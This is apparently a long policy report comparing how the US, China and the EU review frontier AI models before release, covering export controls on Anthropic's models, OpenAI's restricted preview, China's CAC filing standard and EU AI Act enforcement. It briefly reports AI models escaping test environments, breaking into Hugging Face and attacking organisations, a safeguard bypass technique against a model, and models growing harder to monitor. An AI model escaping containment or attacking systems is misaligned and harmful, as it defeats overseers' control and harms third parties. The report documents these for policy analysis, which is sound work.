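Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for some US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while the German broadcaster DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. In August, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100, with no published rules on who was eligible.

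The less restricted model, Mythos 5, came back first. A government worried about diversion can guard against it more easily among a short list of known American organisations than among the general public, and defenders had the most use for Mythos 5.

To fix Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal some information but not enough to help an attacker. This figure covers only the technique Amazon found, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists new ones. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

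CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is hard to check because, according to De Mooy, the administration had reportedly told CAISI, days after Trump signed the June order, to stop publishing its assessments. If Anthropic's summary is right, CAISI's praise covers the safeguards that were in place on 12 June, so either the original danger was small or the Commerce Department was applying a stricter standard than its own testers.

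The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The technical fix was only part of the reason. DW reported that Lutnick wrote, in a letter seen by Reuters, that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

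Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day:

- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its own staff will work alongside the evaluators.
- It will notify officials when it finds significant bypasses or patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
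- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of these extend work that Anthropic was already doing, and the company presents them as its own proposals, but several have little to do with the bypass that started the dispute. No company could have predicted from the Amazon report alone that resolving the dispute would include computing power for government research. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the outcome "good news" but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, an email security company.

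Fable 5 returned on Wednesday 1 July. Cybersecurity News counts an 18-day standoff and De Mooy a 19-day shutdown. Both are reasonable, because the controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, and customers waited one more day for Fable 5. Counting both 12 June and 30 June also gives 19. Some US organisations had Mythos 5 back after 14 days. On 30 June, when it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners at home and abroad.

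The suspension also affected organisations that had built products on the models. De Mooy writes that universities, health systems and banks now have to consider that a government decision could cut off access to an important supplier without warning. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law, and that this action didn't meet that standard.

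### OpenAI's 13-day preview

On 26 June, the day the government partly eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched a "limited preview" of GPT-5.6. The series had three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol was the most capable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners.

By that day, OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 companies.

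OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report the company's explanation that it sent names and the government gave feedback, but they also write that customers had to be cleared first. If a customer can't have the model until officials are satisfied, the feedback works like an approval. The list of withheld records described in the previous section fits this account. The first government message to an AI company about trusted partners is dated 25 June, the day before the preview began.

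Officials were worried about hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol was its strongest model yet for cybersecurity, but said it was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. But it also said that one reason for a phased release was that tests can't capture every way people might use a model. The preview was therefore partly OpenAI's idea, though the tight limit on customers was the government's.

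OpenAI used the preview for more testing. Its models had already searched for universal jailbreaks for the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and outside experts continued to attack the safeguards during the preview. The company also wanted to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. About 20 selected companies could help with that, but they weren't representative of the people who would soon use GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT.

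The company wrote that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it hoped to work out a "repeatable process" with the administration.

The limits ended without a public letter like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would release the series on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). That was 13 days after the preview began. Including the earlier month of previews, the government had been involved for about six weeks. This happens to resemble the sequence in the executive order, although the framework didn't exist yet. According to De Mooy, the episode showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what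 justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends.

### Could OpenAI have refused?

No law required OpenAI to limit the launch, and the company described its participation as voluntary. But when OpenAI agreed, the export controls on Fable 5 were still in force, and any developer could see what the government could do to a model it was worried about. De Mooy thinks developers probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

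Critics were already calling this a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power", as Roytburg and Nolan report. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". The Anthropic case is good evidence for the critics' claim, because the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, because nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if the company had refused.

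The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider how the Anthropic suspension will affect companies' compliance. A developer might join the voluntary framework hoping to avoid an order like Anthropic's, or it might hesitate to show its models to a government that could use what it learns to restrict them. The Fable 5 case gives little reason for that hesitation, because the report that led to the order came from Amazon's researchers, after the government's own testing before the launch had failed to stop the release.

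### Releases since August

The public knows less about the launches since officials completed the framework than about the two in June, when the companies objected publicly and explained what the government had done. The framework should have made reviews easier to follow from outside.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, cited a US review of the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review was voluntary and that the order behind it disclaims any power to require government approval before release. Completing such a review is therefore a weak credential, since a model can do so without the government having judged it safe. In August, De Mooy had expected companies to want to advertise that their models had completed one.

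The length of the Astra review isn't publicly known. The framework is dated 31 July, 34 days before the launch, so there was just enough time for a full 30-day review under the finished rules. The government could have started earlier, under the draft, or finished in much less time. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", which suggests a much shorter partner phase than for GPT-5.6.

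More is public about some of the other outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Both organisations evaluated the model's alignment, and UK AISI also evaluated how well people can monitor its behaviour.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Selected cyber defenders got it first through Google's Fairwind Program, and vetted ones could use it without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google had not yet confirmed a date for everyone else (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). It released the model generally on 13 October and said it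 would add hundreds of partners to Fairwind (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026).

Argon looks like the sort of model the framework is meant for. It is a closed model with strong cyber capabilities, and Google had read a draft of the framework and agreed in May to let CAISI test its models before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, including for cybersecurity. But it is unclear whether Argon went through the framework and, if it did, how long the review took.

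The defenders had Argon for 13 days before the public did, the same length as the GPT-5.6 preview. That interval doesn't show how long a government review took. Under the executive order, the government gets access before trusted partners do, so any review would probably have finished by 30 September. Google may also have chosen to give defenders a head start without being asked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Outsiders can't tell a delay the government requested from one the company planned unless the government or the company explains it.

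### The four launches compared

The GPT-6 Astra and Argon columns have many gaps, so they can't show whether the framework has made reviews faster or more predictable.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Binding export-control letter, three days after release | Request to limit the launch | Voluntary review, cited by OpenAI's president | Unclear |
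| Notice | Order took effect immediately | About a month of talks, but OpenAI didn't expect such tight limits | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Stated reasons | National security, later "diversion risks" | Concern about cyber capabilities | Not publicly known | No government reason known; Google gave cyber defenders early access |
| Published criteria | None | None | None, as the framework is secret | None, as the framework is secret |
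| Duration | 18 days of controls; 19 days until Fable 5 returned | 13 days of limited access, after about a month of previews | Length of review unknown; wider access planned within days | 13 days of limited access; length of any review unknown |
| Route to clearance | New classifier, CAISI test, promises of cooperation, then a withdrawal letter | More testing and talks with officials; no published decision | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
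| Effect on customers | Everyone lost both models without warning; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 days | Around 20 approved companies at first; others waited | A limited set of organisations first, then paying users | Selected cyber defenders first; others waited |

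## What do China and the European Union tell developers in advance?

China and the European Union publish much more of their rules than the United States does, so they can help show whether publication makes a review predictable. In China, companies must register most public AI services before launch and can look up the scores their models should reach. The EU lets developers release a model without permission, but they must fulfil certain duties first. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines and restrictions.

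### How a chatbot gets registered in China

China's regulations on generative AI, issued in July 2023, require an assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces the requirement. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, it generally applies to any chatbot or image generator that the public can use, and possibly to some products made for businesses. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Some details may have changed since then, but the basic structure remains. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes a "dual filing" requirement, with one filing for the algorithm and another for the generative AI service.

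Suppose a Chinese company has built Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, and wants to launch it as a public chatbot. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC. This is mostly a formality.
2. It tests Heron and its training data against a published security standard, or pays an outside agency to do so, and writes a report.
3. It sends the report to the provincial CAC office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
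4. It creates test accounts for the regulator. Officials, or possibly contractors working for them, then question Heron themselves.
5. If they aren't satisfied, the company adjusts Heron and they test it again. There can be several rounds.
6. The CAC accepts the filing and publishes it, and the company can launch Heron.

Even the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise disagreed about whether a company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the documents to Beijing.

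An application that calls a model the CAC has already accepted needs only a registration, which the local or provincial office handles, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. A start-up that builds on an accepted model can therefore avoid most of the steps above.

### The published scores

The security standard used in step 2 first appeared as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. The main figures are the same in both versions.

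| What the company prepares or tests | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Questions for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Risks the questions must cover | 31, with at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14 |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90%, in a random sample of at least 1,000 questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
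| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500; it may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Training data checked by hand | At least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | At least 10% of the total, of which 98% must be acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly |

The 31 risks include eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values" and nine kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

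If Heron answers 1,000 sampled questions, at least 900 of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. It must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. A developer can run these tests itself before it contacts any official.

However, the company writes the questions. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so it can choose which risks the other 870 cover. Suppose it includes 50 questions about separatism. If Heron failed all 50 and passed everything else, it would score about 97.5%, well above the pass mark, but the CAC seems very unlikely to accept that model. A good score on the published test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the official one.

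The numbers are also less binding than they look. In the 2024 version, the pass rate and refusal rates were requirements, but the minimum of 2,000 questions was a recommendation, and missing it couldn't change the overall result of the assessment. The 2025 version keeps the 90% pass rate in its main text but puts the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates in an appendix marked "for Reference". The main text only requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. Companies that want the CAC's approval will probably try to meet the figures in the appendix anyway.

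The 2024 version allowed a company that failed a requirement to explain that it had used another method and prove that it worked equally well. If the company did the assessment itself, at least three senior people, including its legal representative, had to sign the report. The translators of the 2025 version, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how enforceable its stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so often.

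These tests mostly measure something different from the American and British ones. The 2024 version told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons. But it set no pass rate for these dangers, and none is listed separately among the 31 risks. A model could meet every published figure without anyone measuring how well it can break into a computer network.

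### What the officials ask

Officials haven't published what they test when they log in to their accounts, so a company can't look up the questions or the score it needs. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the main concern would be the content of the model's answers.

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies now only have to register their security assessments and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan, since officials test public chatbots before launch and can keep them offline. One lawyer said a company can't really fail because it can always adjust its model and try again, though repeated attempts may still be a burden.

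In the interviews, the lawyers also described procedures that kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide to another's. The system was then less than a year old. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs, and the 2025 standard added much more detail about how to carry out an assessment. Both may have made the process more predictable, although the official tests could still be as hard to anticipate as before.

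Officials probably have the most discretion over political content. The standard's list of forbidden content includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. It ends with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so the published list isn't complete. The company needs at least 200 blocked keywords for each political risk, twice as many as for each kind of discrimination.

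The company can't make Heron refuse every political question, because the bank of questions that Heron should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. Heron must talk about Chinese history while avoiding anything that harms the national image. For a question about a disputed event, the company has to guess which answers officials will accept, or whether they would prefer a refusal. The standard sets the percentages of the company's own questions that Heron must handle correctly, but it doesn't provide the answers.

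China is quite open about censoring chatbots. Publishing a standard helps developers prepare for it but doesn't limit what a government can put in it.

### How long does registration take?

There is little good evidence on how long China's model filing takes. A guide from Tech Jack Solutions puts the initial provincial review at 10 working days, but that leaves out the rest of the process, including the informal talks companies usually have with officials before they file. AppInChina, which sells services to companies entering the Chinese market, says in *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* that the algorithm filing, the easier of the two, takes up to 40 working days. Heron's developer can't work out from either figure how long the model filing will take if officials ask for several rounds of changes.

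China's official counts show how many generative AI services have completed filing, but not how long they waited. By the end of 2024, companies had completed filings for 302 services, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and included DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025)). Another 48 services completed filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

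The CAC accepted an average of about 20 services a month in 2024, 15 a month in early 2025 and 24 a month in early 2026. It publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies are waiting. At 24 acceptances a month, the average wait would be about one month with 24 services in the queue and about ten months with 240.

There were signs of a queue in 2024. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full process for high-risk models. That May, the Chinese technology news site 36kr counted 305 models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The CAC had not necessarily held up the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. The hurdles are much higher for public products than for business ones, so Bit Wise said that some companies might focus on business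 customers, or launch abroad while they waited.

### What the EU expects before a launch

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. It has rules for all general-purpose models, which the Commission defines as those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

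Heron's planned training run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 times the EU threshold, so its developer would know before training began that the run would exceed the threshold. The next section covers the arguments about compute thresholds.

Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
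- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers

Heron's developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The notification might therefore be due months before the launch. In it, the developer can argue that Heron doesn't pose systemic risks despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The developer can release the model without waiting for a reply.

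The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act or find another way to comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to write a general framework for managing risks and then a Model Report on each model. In each report, they describe the model and what it can do, explain how they assessed and reduced the risks, and say why they think the remaining risks are acceptable.

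Developers must normally give the Commission's AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, and the developer sends an interim report without delay, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later. Heron's full report could therefore arrive three weeks after the model went on sale. Even a report delivered on time could arrive on launch day, too late for officials to read it before the public had the model.

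The Code names the main dangers developers must consider: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it sets no threshold like China's 90% pass rate. Each developer defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Heron's developer knows which dangers to cover in its report but can't look up how much hacking ability would be too much.

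Some of the rest needs interpretation too. The Code's Commitment 8 is about who at a company is responsible for managing risk. In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on what this commitment means, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for companies. The report is helpful, but developers had to work without it for more than a year after the Code appeared.

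Critics think the system trusts developers too much. In a November open letter to EU leaders, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

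### What the Commission can do to a model

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to check such claims itself since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million.

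The European Commission has published its procedure for evaluating models in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, about a week after the Commission's powers did. When the Commission wants to evaluate a model, it must specify what access it needs, under what conditions and by when. It can ask for the model's source code and its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. It can also require the same access as the developer's own employees, and make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the tests from the logs.

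Developers have rights in return. The Commission must consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with the developer or a competitor in the previous 12 months, and the developer can object if it thinks the expert isn't independent. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. Anthropic had none of these rights when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5.

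The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. Before opening a case, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. The Commission could therefore block Heron before anyone had completed an evaluation.

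The technology industry had objected to this power in the draft. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argued that the AI Act allows interim orders only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not against the models underneath them. Restricting a model could disrupt many products that depend on it. The trade group also complained that companies would have no right to be heard first. Its first point is debatable, since the Act lets the Commission restrict models but doesn't explicitly mention doing so before a case begins. The final regulation kept the power and didn't add a hearing to that clause. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act, but it makes an exception for urgent cases, and the Commission could use this power only in urgent cases.

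The regulation's rules on evaluations also set no deadline for the Commission to finish one. Heron can stay on the market in the meantime, so this matters less than it would in an approval system, but the developer wouldn't know when to expect a result.

### The first months of EU enforcement

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these companies, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then.

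Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some developers did not receive the security questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them. A company with good contacts in Brussels may therefore deal with the Commission informally while another gets a formal letter.

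The hardest case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article in Rapporteur.

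On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson, however, said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced the investigations.

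The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this puts both cases outside the Commission's powers. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks real organisations is plainly operating in those conditions. But nobody had planned a real-world test, so the exemption may still apply.

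If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over how a developer tests a dangerous model until the model is for sale, even if it has known about the model for months.

The Commission may also lack the staff to examine many models closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission has also invited outside experts to a workshop on how to evaluate models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*), which suggests it is still working out some of its methods.

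More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had not announced a formal case. In the US, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. The cases differ because customers were using Fable 5, whereas the break-in was already over. But the comparison suggests that a published procedure won't make officials act quickly.

### What a developer can know in advance

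The table shows what Heron's developer could find out in each system before it submits anything.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules likely to apply? | Yes for a public chatbot; less clear for a business product | Yes above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add smaller models |
| What must the developer submit? | A known set of documents, including its own test questions | A notification, then a Model Report if it has signed the Code |
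| What result is good enough? | 90% acceptable answers on the company's own questions; the official pass mark is unpublished | No common score; the developer proposes its own limits |
| What will officials test? | Unpublished | The Commission decides case by case |
| When can the model launch? | When the CAC accepts the filing | When the developer chooses, unless the Commission restricts it |
| How long could officials take? | No reliable public figure | No deadline for an evaluation |
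| What can the developer do about a bad result? | Change the model and try again | Respond to preliminary findings within at least 21 days, if the Commission is considering a fine |

Publishing the Chinese standard and the EU Code has made it easier for developers to prepare. A small Chinese company can read the same standard as Baidu, and a small European one can read the same Code as OpenAI, while most American start-ups cannot read the US framework. But neither government has published the threshold that matters most to developers, which in China is the result a model needs in officials' own tests and in the EU is the amount of risk that would lead the Commission to act.

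The EU is still much more predictable about launch dates, mainly because developers don't need approval. Heron's maker could announce a European release date months ahead and would probably keep to it. In China, the company could get a perfect score on its own 2,000 questions and still not know which month it could release Heron.

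## How can a developer know whether its model will be reviewed?

Developers in the United States may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold for government review, because the benchmarks are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm adds that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. In October, Conner still listed which models are covered among the framework's open questions. In the EU, by contrast, Heron's developer could tell from the public rules that it would have to notify the Commission.

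The difference comes mainly from the choice of trigger. A developer needs a trigger it can apply before paying for training, and the public needs one that is hard to avoid and doesn't go out of date quickly. None of the five main candidates meets all three requirements.

| Trigger | Can a developer apply it before training ends? | How could a developer avoid it? | How does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|
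| Training compute | Yes, from the planned size and data | Train a small model on a large one's answers, or add ability after the main run | Quickly, as training runs grow and methods improve |
| Measured capability | Only as a forecast | Test the model with too little effort | A fixed score soon becomes ordinary |
| Developer size or spending | Usually, from its accounts and budget | Split the work between companies | The same money buys more computing each year |
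| Form of release | Yes, because the developer chooses it | Choose the exempt form | Slowly, but it says little about what a model can do |
| Designation by an official | No, unless the official answers early | Hard to design around, though lobbying may help | The official can update it at any time, so earlier decisions are a poor guide |

### Working out the compute

Suppose Heron's developer is also planning a smaller model, Wren, with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It wants to train Wren on 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is

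compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Wren this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Wren is therefore above the EU's 10^25 line but below the 10^26 line in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives as the other main example of a compute threshold. The developer can work this out before it rents any chips. It can also work out that, to stay below the EU line with 400 billion parameters, it would have to cut the training data to about 4.2 trillion tokens, which would probably make Wren a much worse model.

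The estimate is rough, but Wren is far enough from both lines that a 20% error wouldn't matter, though it might for a model close to a line. Companies don't necessarily track the exact compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Regulators can't easily check it either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures from developers.

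A compute line is attractive mainly because it exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But there is little agreement on where to set the line. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Of the four that give figures, two would ban a training run as large as Wren's, while the other two would allow it with a licence or monitoring and ban only runs above 10^27.

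Compute lines also go out of date in two ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a line that covers only the largest models today will soon cover many ordinary ones. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the line. A regulator that raises the line to exempt ordinary models will miss more of the efficient but dangerous ones.

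### What the estimate misses

Suppose that after the main run, Wren's developer uses reinforcement learning to make Wren better at finding software flaws. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This extra training takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises Wren's total by less than 6%, to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but Wren's hacking ability could rise much more. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that extra training of this kind can improve performance significantly with very little compute.

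A model can also do better when it has more computation at the time of use, known as inference. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Wren uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP if it works on a problem for a million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the limit at which Mythos Preview was still improving in the UK tests, Wren uses 8 × 10^19 FLOP, only about 1/450,000 of its training compute. Wren could fail a hacking test with a million tokens and pass it with 100 million, though its training compute would be the same in both cases.

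None of the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares counts inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests including it, but customers often decide how much to use after the model is released. Testing every model with the same large inference budget would probably be easier for a regulator, although that would be a test of capability rather than a compute threshold.

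*Beyond Training* lists four ways to stay under a compute line, which it takes from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: using extra inference, fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further for particular tasks), reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, is another way. If the developer trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of Wren's output, the compute estimate would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU line, unless the rule also counted the compute that went into Wren.

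### Other ways to choose models

A capability trigger avoids many of these problems because it is based on the capabilities that worry the government, however the model acquired them. But until the model is finished, the developer can only forecast its result by testing smaller models or unfinished versions. A threshold set at a fixed score would also become outdated. At the UK institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber capabilities would grow nearly sixfold in a year, and a level that only one model had reached would become common.

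Some definitions avoid this by comparing models with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The paper also quotes a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That definition covers a model that outperforms every model "widely deployed for at least 12 months". Wren's developer could apply the Forum's definition fairly well, since it can look up which models were in wide use a year before its planned launch.

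If the federal framework leaves "state-of-the-art" as vague as reports suggest, a rival's launch the week before Wren's might change whether Wren counts as state-of-the-art. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that companies and the White House might interpret the term differently, although models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably be covered. A smaller company whose model is close to theirs has a harder time predicting whether it will be reviewed.

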